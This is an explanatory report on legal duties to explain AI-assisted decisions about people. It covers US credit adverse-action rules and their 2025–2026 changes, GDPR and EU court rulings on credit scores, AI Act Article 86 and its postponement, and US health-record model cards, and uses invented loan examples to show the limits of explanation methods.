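# Transparency and explanation in AI decisions about people: legal duties, explanation methods and audits

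## What transparency means when a model decides about a person

Banks, insurers, hospitals, employers and public bodies use statistical models to decide, or help decide, who gets a loan, a policy, a treatment, a job interview or a benefit. Laws in the United States and the European Union often require them to disclose that they use such a model, how it works in general, and why it gave a particular result. This duty is usually called transparency. An explanation is narrower and states which inputs led a model to one result, and how. Computer scientists have developed many methods, known as explainable AI or XAI, for explaining the results of models too complicated to read directly.

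A customer applies to a bank for credit. The bank's model computes a risk score from what the bank knows about her, and the bank lends if the score is below 0.5. If her score is 0.58, the bank refuses. State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) presented a similar loan application to a group of legal experts in *The explanation dialogues*.

She will want to know why, and whether she can do anything about it. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) says an explanation might help her understand the decision, contest it, or change her behaviour to get a better result next time. An explanation that helps with one of these may not help with another. Learning that the bank has recorded a job as ended that she still holds would give her grounds to contest the decision, even though she has no behaviour to change. Advice to pay down a credit card would only help her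 get a better result next time.

The loan officer who sees the 0.58 before the letter goes out must instead decide whether to follow the score. That depends partly on what the model leaves out. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives an example from American courts, where judges use a proprietary score called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The score does not include the seriousness of the current crime. Judges are supposed to consider it themselves, but Rudin suspects that many do not know it is missing.

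An auditor is less concerned with this one customer than with the thousands of decisions around hers, and wants to know whether the system complies with the law and the bank's own lending policy. Engineers mostly want to know how to find and fix faults. Researchers designed explanation methods chiefly for engineers, according to *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023), so the applicant, the officer and the auditor are using tools made for a different purpose.

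### Four things called transparency

Official definitions of transparency tend to combine several duties. The commentary *Transparency Obligations* quotes Recital 27 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI systems, which includes traceability, explainability, notice to people who deal with a system, and information for the organisations that use it. For the refused loan, it helps to separate these duties, because a bank can do well on one and badly on another.

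The least demanding duty is to tell people that the bank uses a model. *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) traces this demand to a 1973 US government report, which held that there must be no personal-data system "whose very existence is secret". One line on the application form would satisfy it, but the customer still wouldn't know how the model produced the 0.58. The bank could also truthfully tell her that it refused her because of missed payments, without ever mentioning a model. She might then not think to ask for a human to review the case, which EU law lets her do after some fully automated decisions.

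A general description of the system covers the kinds of data it uses, the purpose of the score and its consequences. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017), in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, point out that a lender can give this description before or after it decides, but can normally give the reasons for a particular decision only afterwards. Our bank might publish the model's inputs and its 0.5 threshold without telling the customer which input led to her rejection. The description may also never reach her. If the bank bought its model, EU law calls the vendor the provider and the bank the deployer. Under *Recital 72* of the EU AI Act, providers should design high-risk systems, including those for credit scoring, so that deployers can understand how they work. This doesn't help the applicant if the bank keeps the information to itself. Firms may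 do so to protect a trade secret or because they fear that applicants will game the score. Selbst and Barocas observe that neither motive is unique to machine learning.

When most people ask for an explanation, they mean the reasons for a particular decision. But those reasons can be true and complete even when the system breaks the law. Suppose the bank refuses applicants from one ethnic group twice as often as equally reliable applicants from another. The customer's letter could not reveal this because, as Selbst and Barocas stress, she sees only her own outcome and has no refusal rates to compare it with.

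Finding that pattern requires access to the model, the data and the stored decisions. An audit, in which someone who did not build a system examines it against a stated standard, depends on this access. The *Equal Credit Opportunity Act Amendments of 1976* treat access separately from the duty to give reasons, and state that nothing in the law stops a court or agency from obtaining a lender's credit standards. Inspectors may examine everything and find no fault without the applicant learning the reasons for the decision. If a bank sends every applicant a clear letter but admits no inspectors, nobody can check whether the letters are true. Publishing the source code would not solve either problem very well, because most applicants cannot read it.

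### Why a score can be hard to read

In this setting, a model is a rule that turns facts about a person into a number, called the score. Each of these facts, such as income or the number of missed payments, is a feature. The cut-off is the score at which the decision changes, here 0.5.

The traditional form of such a rule is the scorecard, which gives each answer some points and adds them up. Anyone with the card can redo the sum, but the results were not always easy to explain. Selbst and Barocas recount two examples from the legal scholar Winnie Taylor, writing in 1980. In her hypothetical card with eight features, an applicant falls one point short, so a slightly better answer on any of the eight would have won the loan, and it is unclear which one to give as the reason. Her other example, a real lender's system, gave 39 points to people who had lived at their address for less than six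 months, 30 to those who had lived there somewhat longer, and 27 to those who had been there between a year and a half and about three and a half years. Applicants did not get 39 points again until they had stayed seven and a half years. An applicant could look up her points in that table and still not understand why it favoured newcomers. Selbst and Barocas call a rule nonintuitive when people can see it but cannot make sense of it.

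They use another word, inscrutable, for models whose rules are too many and too entangled for anyone to work through in their head. The bank in the study by State and colleagues uses such a model, a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees, each a branching series of questions about the applicant. The model is hard to follow less because of the number of features than because the features interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the value of another.

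Suppose the customer has missed two payments and recently moved house. The invented figures below illustrate the problem by showing how the model would respond to people otherwise like her.

| | Settled address | Recent move |
|---|---|---|
| No missed payments | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Two missed payments | 0.42 | 0.58 |

Missed payments add 0.02 for someone with a settled address and 0.15 for someone who has just moved, as she had. A scorecard would have a single entry for missed payments. This model has none, so any method that reports one number for them has to adopt some convention for dividing up the joint effect. Either a clean payment record or a settled address alone would have brought her under 0.5. All this can be seen in a table with four cells, but there is no such table for a model with fifty features.

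A local explanation concerns one person's score, while a global explanation describes how the model behaves across many people. In the same example, the two can rank a factor differently. If few applicants combine a recent move with missed payments, a global explanation may correctly rank length of residence near the bottom, even though it made the difference in this case. *Explaining Explainability* (Bauer, Gill and colleagues, 2025), a paper on credit scoring, matches local explanations to consumers, who want to contest or improve a score, and global ones to developers and banking supervisors, who look for patterns that might point to discrimination.

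### Readable models and explanations added afterwards

A bank can give reasons for its decisions in two ways. It can use an interpretable model, such as a scorecard or a short list of rules, whose structure is simple enough to serve as the explanation. Or it can train whatever model predicts best and then apply a separate method to work out why the model gave its score. Computer scientists call the result a post hoc explanation.

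Rudin argues that the bank should use the interpretable model for high-stakes decisions, partly because such models usually lose little or no accuracy. A rule list that uses only age and the number of past crimes predicts rearrest about as well as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the competing algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the models helped the team find errors in the data and improved the predictions by more than that. Bauer and colleagues are less hopeful about lending, because they think the processes behind repayment are unlikely to be simple and that complex models therefore often predict better. In their view, the people who stand to gain are those whom traditional scores serve badly, such as recent migrants and the young.

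The disagreement is probably smaller than it looks. Rudin's claim is about structured data with meaningful features, which describes an ordinary loan form quite well. Bauer and colleagues are writing about lenders that also use behavioural and digital traces. Which of them is right about a given bank depends on the data its model uses, and the bank can find out by training both kinds of model and comparing them.

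Rudin's other argument is about faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation describes what the model actually did. Many post hoc methods build a second, simpler model that imitates the first. If the imitation were perfect, she reasons, the bank would not need the original, so the imitation must be wrong for some applicants. One that agrees with the original 90% of the time misdescribes the decision for one applicant in ten. Even when the two models give the same output, they may reach it in different ways. A model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history will give results that correlate with race, and an imitation could match most of them with a rule based on race, which the original never used.

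This argument is strong against explanations presented as substitutes for the whole model, but weaker against more limited ones. A counterfactual explanation, such as "With a settled address you would have scored 0.42", describes a small change to the inputs that would have changed the decision. It leaves out a great deal, but it is not an approximation, and the bank can verify it by running the model once more.

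A convincing explanation is easy to mistake for a faithful one. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) calls convincingness "plausibility" and suggests that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when the explanation has legal consequences. If the loan customer were told that her income was too low, she would likely believe it. She might spend a year earning more, apply again with the same address history and missed payments, and be no better off. Even a faithful explanation doesn't guarantee that the decision was right, because the model can work exactly as described but use false information.

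### Where the principle came from

The duty to give reasons predates machine learning. In 1970, Congress passed the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which gave people access to their credit files. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 banned discrimination in lending, and its 1976 amendments entitled refused applicants to the "specific reasons", which lenders now give in an adverse action notice. According to the Senate's report, this would deter discrimination, educate applicants and let them correct mistakes. The Fifth Circuit applied the requirement in *Fischl v. General Motors Acceptance Corporation* (1983), where a credit supervisor, without using a model, had decided to refuse Terry Fischl a car loan. The lender had consulted a credit report that wrongly listed one of Fischl's two current jobs as past, but told him only that his "credit references are insufficient". The court found the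 phrase misleading or at best too vague to serve any of the purposes in the Senate's report.

The European debate was about whether the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU adopted in 2016 and has applied since 2018, creates a right to explanation. Goodman and Flaxman (2016), in *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, said it would. Wachter and colleagues replied that the phrase "an explanation of the decision reached" appears only in a non-binding recital, and that the binding articles promise general information about the system. Selbst and Powles (2017), in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation*, answered that those articles require "meaningful information about the logic involved", which amounts to a right to explanation, and that information is meaningful if it lets the person do something, such as contest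 the decision. The EU's Court of Justice has since favoured intelligible explanations, in a 2025 ruling on a credit score. No ruling can settle the concern in *Enslaving the Algorithm* that such rights may be a "transparency fallacy", an illusion of remedy.

Whether they do is partly a question of fact, and four kinds of evidence bear on it. Mathematical theory can establish what an explanation of a given form could never reveal to an auditor, if its assumptions hold, but not how often the problem arises in practice. Tests on models can measure whether explanations are faithful. Researchers build a model whose workings they know and check whether the explanation recovers them, but this doesn't show how a reader would interpret the explanation. Studies with people can show whether applicants understand their letters and whether loan officers catch bad scores, but these studies are scarce.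 State and colleagues cite two surveys of the field, in which only about a fifth of explanation methods had been tested with people. Audits and investigations give the most direct evidence about refused customers, because they examine what organisations did to real applicants. But investigators often look where somebody already suspects a fault, so their findings are a better guide to what can go wrong than to how often it does.

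## The reasons owed to people refused credit

A lender in the United States must give reasons to nearly everyone it turns down, whether a model or a loan officer made the decision. It must name the factors that counted most against the applicant, but it does not have to explain how they counted. In the EU, the best-known right to an explanation requires a lender to describe how it used the applicant's data, but this right covers only decisions that a computer makes alone, and the applicant has to ask for the explanation.

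### When an American lender must write

The duty to give reasons comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) and is detailed in Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, issues and interprets. A lender must send a notice whenever it takes "adverse action", which includes refusing an application, closing an existing account, and worsening an account's terms, unless the change affects substantially all accounts of the same class. An informal enquiry can count as an application. If someone asks whether she could get a mortgage and the lender tells her no because of a past bankruptcy, it has refused an application.

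Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, the lender has 30 days to tell the applicant its decision once it has all the information it normally considers. If it makes a counteroffer, such as a smaller loan, and she does not accept, it has 90 days from the offer to notify her. The notice must either give the reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. If she has to ask, she has 60 days to do it, and the lender has another 30 to reply. Under these rules, she could therefore wait four months after completing an application to get the reasons.

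Lenders that received no more than 150 applications in the previous year may give the whole notice orally. Business applicants with revenues above $1 million get written reasons only if they request them in writing.

### What counts as a specific reason

A lender must give the principal reasons for refusing credit, and they must be specific. It may not simply write that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. So the bank whose model gave its customer a risk score of 0.58 cannot just tell her that the limit was 0.5. The examples below come from the CFPB's official commentary on the regulation, *Comment for 1002.9*, and from its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), which it has since withdrawn. The last two rows are based on the circular, which said only that the vague versions would "likely" fail.

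| What counted against the person | Too vague | Specific enough |
|---|---|---|
| Too few references from banks, the only kind the lender considers | "Insufficient credit references" | "Insufficient bank references" |
| Overdue debts in a credit report | That the lender used a credit report | Delinquent credit obligations |
| The applicant's profession | "Insufficient projected income" | The profession itself |
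| Where a cardholder shops | "Purchasing history" | The type of shop, its location or the goods bought |

Lenders might actually use data like those in the last row. In 2008 the Federal Trade Commission accused the lender CompuCredit of limiting customers' credit partly because they had spent money at places such as pawn shops and night clubs.

Under the commentary, the reasons must also "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", which amounts to a legal requirement of faithfulness. The lender may not leave out a principal reason because it looks odd. If it refused the loan because of the age of the applicant's car, it has to say so in the letter, even if she cannot see what her car has to do with repaying debts.

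A lender does not have to tell a rejected applicant how or why a factor counted. It can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the period was too short. This can badly mislead people. Under the scorecard that Winnie Taylor described, someone two years into a tenancy got fewer points than someone who had just moved. A letter citing "length of residence" would probably persuade the tenant to stay where she was, even though moving would have raised her score at once.

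### Choosing the reasons by comparison

Regulation B sets no maximum number of reasons, but the CFPB commentary advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant, and four is the usual limit. A lender whose model has fifty features needs a way to choose which reasons to give. The commentary describes two methods for credit scores. Both select the factors on which the refused applicant's points fell furthest below the average for a reference group. One method uses applicants who only just passed as the reference group, and the other uses all applicants.

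The choice of reference can change the answer. In this invented scorecard, the pass mark is 100 points.

| Factor | Refused applicant | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 20 | 35 | 15 | 38 | 18 |
| Time at address | 10 | 16 | 6 | 30 | 20 |
| Card balances | 15 | 19 | 4 | 26 | 11 |
| Income | 30 | 32 | 2 | 38 | 8 |
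| Total | 75 | 102 | 27 | 132 | 57 |

The applicant did worst on her payment record when compared with people who just passed, and worst on time at address when compared with everyone. Her payment record accounts for more than half of the gap between her and the people who just passed. Both comparisons are correct, but the first is probably more useful to her because she wants to know what kept her from being approved. With only four factors the lender could list them all, but with fifty the two methods might produce quite different letters, and the lender may use either.

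Both methods also assume that each factor has its own points. In the model the bank used to refuse its customer, the effect of her missed payments depended on her recent move, so there is no single figure to compare with an average. The commentary allows any other method whose results are "substantially similar" to theirs, but it is hard to see how a lender could show this for a model to which neither method applies directly. A letter listing "missed payments" and "length of residence" would probably be lawful, but the customer would not learn from it that correcting either one would have got her the loan.

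When a loan officer also assesses applications, the reasons must come from the stage at which the applicant was refused. If the model rejects her, the letter must list factors that the model scored. If she passes the model but the officer refuses her, the letter must list factors that the officer considered. Some lenders send borderline scores to an officer, and if the officer refuses one of these applicants, the letter must draw on both the factors the model scored and those the officer considered.

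The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) requires a separate list. A lender that relies on a credit report and uses a credit score must disclose the score and up to four "key factors" that lowered it, in order of importance, or five if one is the number of recent inquiries about the person's credit. These factors explain the score, not the lender's decision, so they do not satisfy ECOA. The two lists can differ and both be accurate. For example, an applicant's score might be low mainly because of high card balances, while the lender refused her because she had only just started her job.

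### Complex models after the CFPB withdrew its guidance

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) says that lenders must give specific reasons for refusing credit, even when the complexity of their algorithms prevents them from identifying those reasons. A lender therefore cannot lawfully use a model to refuse people credit if it has no way of working out why the model refused them.

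The 2023 circular dealt with lenders' use of the CFPB's sample notices, which include a checklist of common reasons for refusing credit. A lender with an unusual model might tick whichever reason comes closest. The CFPB said this would break the law if the ticked reason did not match the real one. The lender would have to change the form, or tick "other" and write the reason in.

Some of the industry's lawyers disagreed. Covington's *CFPB Circular on AI Credit Denials at Odds With Existing Law* (2023) objected that the agency had consulted nobody, had created legal uncertainty and was hostile to new technology. The rules do contain a tension, because a lender might argue that if "length of residence" is specific enough, "purchasing history" is too. The CFPB answered that a precise name matters more when the lender does not have to explain the factor's connection to creditworthiness and the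 applicant is unlikely to guess it. That seems right, since "purchasing history" could refer to hundreds of inputs and the lender has to name the one it scored.

On 12 May 2025 the CFPB withdrew both circulars along with dozens of other guidance documents. It gave general reasons in its notice in the Federal Register (2025). The agency wanted to keep guidance only where it was necessary and reduced the burden on companies, it was cutting back enforcement, and it thought nobody was entitled to rely on documents that had never been binding. The agency also said that its guidance had often gone beyond the statutes, but it did not argue that either circular had.

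The legal duties therefore remain much as they were. The statute still requires specific reasons, and the regulation and its commentary still require accurate ones. The warning against ticking the closest box is in the regulation's appendix, so it did not depend on the circular. None of these texts makes an exception for complex models. Lenders no longer have an official statement of how the rules apply to things like professions and shopping habits. They are also under less pressure to comply, because the CFPB said that it would not prioritise action against companies that ignored the withdrawn guidance. State officials can still enforce federal consumer finance law, and refused applicants can go to court, as Terry Fischl did over his car loan.

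### The 2026 change to Regulation B

The agency then changed the regulation itself. For almost fifty years, Regulation B had recognised disparate impact. Under this test, a lending rule that was neutral on paper could be unlawful if it disadvantaged one group, such as an ethnic group, more than others, unless the lender had a legitimate business need that it could not reasonably meet in a less harmful way. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule published in April, removed the test and stated that ECOA does not provide for it. The rule took effect on 21 July.

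The CFPB's changes to Regulation B did not alter the rules on adverse action notices. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, an analysis critical of the changes, lists these notices and record keeping among the parts left alone. *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, an analysis by the law firm Cooley, adds that lenders still may not discriminate on purpose, including by choosing a neutral-looking factor as a stand-in for race. State laws and the Fair Housing Act may still impose liability for disparate impact.

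Even so, the rule changes what an applicant can do with her reasons. Suppose again that a bank refuses applicants from one ethnic group twice as often as equally reliable applicants from another. Under the old text, those figures could support an ECOA claim and the bank would have had to justify its model, but now whoever brings the claim has to prove intent. A list of factors will rarely prove intent, although a surprising reason, such as where she shops, might lead the applicant or her lawyer to suspect that the factor is a stand-in for ethnicity.

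In May, another rule dropped the reasons for refusal from the data that lenders must report about small-business loans, according to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*. A business owner can still get the reasons for her own refusal, but regulators will not have a national set of reasons to search for patterns.

The April rule may not survive in court. The National Fair Housing Alliance has sued in Washington to overturn it, and two more organisations sued in Massachusetts on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). The CFPB's main argument is that the Act never mentions effects. But the 1976 Senate report, which also set out the purposes of giving reasons, said courts were free to consider the effects of a lender's practices. The Supreme Court has never decided whether a lender's practices can violate ECOA because of their effects.

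### When a European credit score is itself a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions, such as when the decision is necessary for a contract, but the person can then give her own view, contest the result and ask for a human to step in. Article 15(1)(h) lets her obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and likely consequences of the processing.

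The duty to explain is hard to apply when a credit agency calculates a score and a bank refuses the loan, because the bank may not know how the agency calculated the score. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would have no duty to explain, and the applicant might not be able to find out how the score was calculated.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA (C-634/21). A bank had refused a woman a loan, and when she asked SCHUFA how it had reached her score, it answered only in general terms. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. Article 22 of the GDPR then applies to the agency, even though the bank decides whether to lend. The ruling does not settle how strong the score's influence must be, and a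 bank can more easily argue that the score was not decisive if its staff often depart from it.

### The ten-euro phone contract

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) concerned what the agency then has to explain. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her credit standing too poor, yet the score she later obtained was very good. An Austrian court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by failing to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment, or at least a sufficient account of why it could not. When she tried to enforce that ruling, another court had to decide what the company must hand over, and it referred the question to the Court of Justice.

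*Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) describes the Court's reasoning. The judges began with the words "meaningful information", which differ between language versions of the GDPR, and read the versions as complementing one another. They then considered other provisions of the GDPR, which require companies to communicate in a concise and intelligible form. Finally, they considered the purpose of the information and concluded that Article 15 had to include a right to an explanation, because someone can hardly contest an automated decision under Article 22 without knowing how it was made. This settled an academic dispute dating from 2016, largely in favour of those who had found such a right in the GDPR.

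The ruling of 27 February 2025 requires the company to describe the "procedure and principles actually applied", so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, says it "could" be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. The Court's wording offers this as one way to comply, though some commentators have presented it as a duty. The bank could use a counterfactual explanation, telling its customer what she would have scored with a settled address.

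The Court also held that a company cannot satisfy the duty by handing over an algorithm or a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. For example, a customer would learn almost nothing from a printout of the hundreds of decision trees in a random forest, even though it would contain everything the model did.

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court ruled that a company cannot decide for itself to withhold information on that ground. The company must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. National law also may not exclude access as a rule whenever trade secrets are at stake.

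Bauer and colleagues explain that Austrian authorities can examine a credit agency's secrets in private, whereas German applicants have to enforce their right to an explanation in the civil courts, which have no such procedure. German confidentiality orders restrain outsiders but not the opposing party. A German credit agency risks having to reveal its secrets to the person suing it, and that person risks never finding out whether the agency has disclosed enough. Courts and authorities may also lack the expertise to tell a good technical explanation from a poor one.

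### A right that does not depend on full automation

The GDPR right does not apply if a human makes a real decision. The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225) closes much of this gap for consumer loans. Its Article 18(8) applies whenever an assessment of creditworthiness "involves" automated processing of personal data, so the right remains even if a loan officer is involved. Consumers can ask the lender for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. They can also give their own view and ask for a review. As adopted in 2023, the Directive requires member states to apply these rules from 20 November 2026. Article 86 of the AI Act adds a more general right to an explanation of the role a high-risk AI system played in a decision.

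Article 22 may become more permissive. In November 2025, as part of its Digital Omnibus package, the European Commission proposed to rewrite it as a list of cases in which fully automated decisions are allowed. The proposed text would let a company treat such a decision as necessary for a contract even where a human could have made it. That would make it easier for lenders to automate refusals, but people would keep the right to human intervention and to contest the result.

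### Whether machine-learning scores can supply the reasons

Bauer and colleagues doubt that complex models fit this way of thinking at all. They argue that legislators had human decision makers in mind. Someone with a low score wants to know why it was not a high one, and expects a cause that she can dispute or act on. A machine-learning model has only found correlations, possibly among hundreds of interacting variables. Bauer and colleagues call the results of explanation methods "second-hand explanations", because the methods build a new model to explain one that nobody can read. They say that lawyers do not yet appreciate how these explanations work or where they fail, but they do not say that courts must reject them.

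Its other concern is who picks the explanation, because the same refusal can have many correct ones and the bank has an interest in which of them the applicant sees. The bank could suggest that she earn more but leave out a change that would expose unlawful treatment. Data protection law creates a further difficulty, because some methods compare the applicant with past customers whose data the bank collected to train its model, and the GDPR limits the reuse of personal data for new purposes. A bank might therefore break one part of the GDPR by complying with another, though courts that have ordered such explanations seem to assume that the reuse is lawful.

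The best reply to the argument about causes is that it treats two questions as one. The first is why people with a certain record tend to default, which a model trained on correlations may well be unable to answer. The second is why this model gave this customer 0.58, which has a causal answer because the bank can change one of her inputs, run the model again and see how the score changes. The Court's phrase about the procedure "actually applied" concerns the bank's software. The bank doesn't need a second model for this, as Bauer and colleagues themselves recognise when they describe counterfactual explanations.

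A lender that finds even this too difficult can use a simpler model. SCHUFA appears to have partly done this. Bauer and colleagues report that it relies on logistic regression and gradient tree boosting to avoid the risk of having to disclose more sophisticated models in court. Logistic regression is easy to read because each feature has its own weight, but gradient boosting usually isn't easy to read because it combines many decision trees.

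This reply does not remove the problem of choosing among correct explanations. In 2025 a German court, the Regional Court of Bayreuth, tried to avoid the problem by ordering a credit bureau to disclose the weight of each piece of data and what the score would have been without it. Applied to the bank's customer, this method counts the joint effect of two factors twice. Her score would fall from 0.58 to 0.43 without the missed payments, a difference of 0.15, and to 0.42 without the recent move, a difference of 0.16. These differences add up to 0.31, but removing both factors would lower her score by only 0.18, to 0.40. The method also requires something to replace the removed data. These figures assume a clean record and a settled address, and using an average applicant's details would have given different weights.

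Bauer and colleagues propose moving the choice from the lender to a trusted intermediary. It would hold the model and its training data, write explanations for applicants, report on the model's overall behaviour to regulators, and decide how much to reveal where trade secrets are involved. A public agency would be independent but might be slow and short of expertise, while a private firm would depend on fees from the companies whose models it explained. Either would be less tempted than the bank to pick a flattering explanation, but would still need a reference and a rule for dividing joint effects. Regulation B describes two acceptable references for a scorecard, but the GDPR describes none.

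## Disclosure rules in health care, insurance, public benefits and hiring

People who lose a benefit, a treatment or a job offer because of a model are rarely protected by a rule as specific as the one for American lenders. The EU has created a general right to an explanation that covers many of these decisions, but hardly anyone will be able to use it before December 2027. In the United States, the rules vary by sector and state. Some require information for doctors and nurses, and others require it for the person affected. Several of the most useful rules apply whether or not a model was involved.

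### Which uses the EU treats as high-risk

The AI Act lists high-risk systems in two annexes. Annex I covers AI in products that the EU already regulates, such as medical devices, and Annex III covers stand-alone systems. *Annex III*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes systems that help public authorities decide who is eligible for essential benefits and services, including health care. It also includes systems that assess risks and set prices for life and health insurance, rank emergency calls, triage emergency patients, filter job applications, or inform decisions about promotion and dismissal.

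A system can be high-risk even if a person takes the final decision. The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives the example of a system that scans applications for sickness benefit and flags possible fraud for a case handler, which counts as high-risk because a flag can delay or suspend the benefit. By contrast, a system that summarises medical reports for the official who decides on a health benefit is not subject to the strict rules, on the ground that the official must still review the relevant information in the reports themselves. If the official relied on a summary that left out a symptom, the claimant would have no right under the Act to learn what part the software had played in the decision.

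The gap in insurance is larger. According to the Commission's examples, a model that prices a health policy is high-risk, but a model that assesses whether a claim is valid or how much to pay is not. The Act therefore does not cover a refusal to pay for an operation, which is probably the decision a patient would most want to challenge. She would have to rely on insurance law, or on the GDPR if no human took part in the decision. The examples do not bind the courts, and the Commission's guidelines on classifying high-risk systems were still a draft when consultation closed in July 2026.

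### What Article 86 gives the person affected

The European Commission's *Article 86* entitles a person to "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" in a decision, and of the decision's main elements. The right applies only if the deployer based its decision on the output of an Annex III system and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The person must also consider that the decision harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, though she does not have to prove the harm first.

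Article 86 sets no deadline, and the deployer owes an explanation only to people who ask. It also gives no right to a review or a new decision. Because it covers only systems listed in Annex III, it does not help a patient when software that is high-risk solely as a medical device misreads their scan. The emergency triage systems that the Commission gives as examples make no clinical assessment or diagnosis.

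It is also unclear how much an explanation must contain. Suppose an employer's software ranks 200 applicants and a recruiter interviews the top 20. If the employer told the applicant in 43rd place only this, it would have described the system's role and arguably the main elements of the decision, but she would not know which features lowered her rank or whether the software had misread her work history.

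In *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC argues that the explanation should also cover the data used and how the system reached the result. It relies on the Court of Justice's ruling on the Austrian phone contract. The analogy is good, but Article 86 refers to the system's "role" and the GDPR to the "logic involved", and employers will point to the difference. BEUC also asks for guidelines that would tell deployers to explain decisions without being asked and to give reasons promptly when they refuse an explanation, neither of which Article 86 mentions.

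BEUC wants people to use the explanation to support a complaint. Under Article 85 of the Act (reproduced in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*), anyone with grounds to suspect an infringement can complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that oversees AI systems. The authority must take the complaint into account, but Article 85 does not guarantee the applicant an interview. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reported in 2026 that several member states had not yet appointed all the necessary authorities.

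Article 86 of the EU AI Act applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. AlgoSoc, a research group on algorithms in society, argues that the GDPR may therefore limit its practical effect. Article 86 probably matters more than that suggests, because it covers decisions in which recruiters and case handlers use a model but exercise real judgment, and Article 22 of the GDPR does not. Consumer lending has its own rule for such decisions, but hiring and public benefits have no equally specific one. MediaLaws' *The AI Act's Right to Explanation* notes that public authorities may have further duties under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

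### Whether Article 86 has any effect yet

The strict rules for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Nine days before that date, the EU published *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It moved the date to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, which Cooley notes include medical devices.

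The new dates apply to the first three sections of Chapter III of the Act, which contain the requirements for high-risk systems. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it formally began to apply on 2 August 2026. A woman who lost her unemployment benefit that autumn might reasonably have thought she could use it.

Two other provisions make this very doubtful. Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, and the rule that gives Annex III systems that status is in the postponed part of the Act. A claimant might argue that being listed in Annex III is enough, but the revised Article 111(2) is harder to overcome. For high-risk systems on the market before the postponed date, which include all those in use in 2026, the Act applies to operators, including deployers, only if the system's design changes significantly from that date on.

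Article 86 very likely gives nobody an enforceable right to an explanation before 2 December 2027, because Article 111(2) exempts operators from the whole Regulation and makes no exception for Article 86. A claimant's best argument would be that the EU meant this exemption to give companies time to adapt their products, and that explaining a decision requires no redesign. The recitals of the new law offer some support, since they discuss the exemption mainly in terms of providers and product requirements, but a recital cannot override an article. The Act's duty to tell people that a high-risk system is involved is also postponed, so many of them would not know there was anything to ask about.

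Even after that date, the right will extend to older systems only gradually. According to the recitals, the exemption applies to a type and model of system, not to each copy. An employer could buy a screening product in 2029 and owe applicants no explanation under Article 86, as long as the vendor first sold that product before December 2027 and had not significantly changed its design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, so a benefit claimant may have to wait until then for the right. A job applicant whom an old system ranks poorly may never get it.

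### Information for American clinicians

American health regulators have mostly tried to inform clinicians. The federal office for health information technology (ONC, 2024) published the HTI-1 rule in January 2024, which set conditions for certifying electronic health record software. Certified software supports care at more than 96% of US hospitals, according to Health IT Answers' *HHS Finalizes Rule to Advance Health IT Interoperability and Algorithm Transparency*.

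From January 2025, certified software that offered a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, had to make 31 facts about the tool available to its users. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists what they covered, including who built and funded the tool, the patients it was meant for, its known risks, its training data, and how well it performed. The industry calls such a description a model card. Patients had no right to see the card, and it did not explain individual alerts. A nurse might learn from it that nobody had tested the model on children, but not why the model had flagged a particular patient.

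ONC finalised the repeal of this model card requirement on 26 October 2026, in a rule known as HTI-5. The office had proposed dropping 34 of its 60 certification criteria but dropped only 14, according to Vaidya's *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (2026). Most of the rule takes effect on 27 December, 60 days after its publication on 28 October, and the rest on 1 January 2027, according to ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026).

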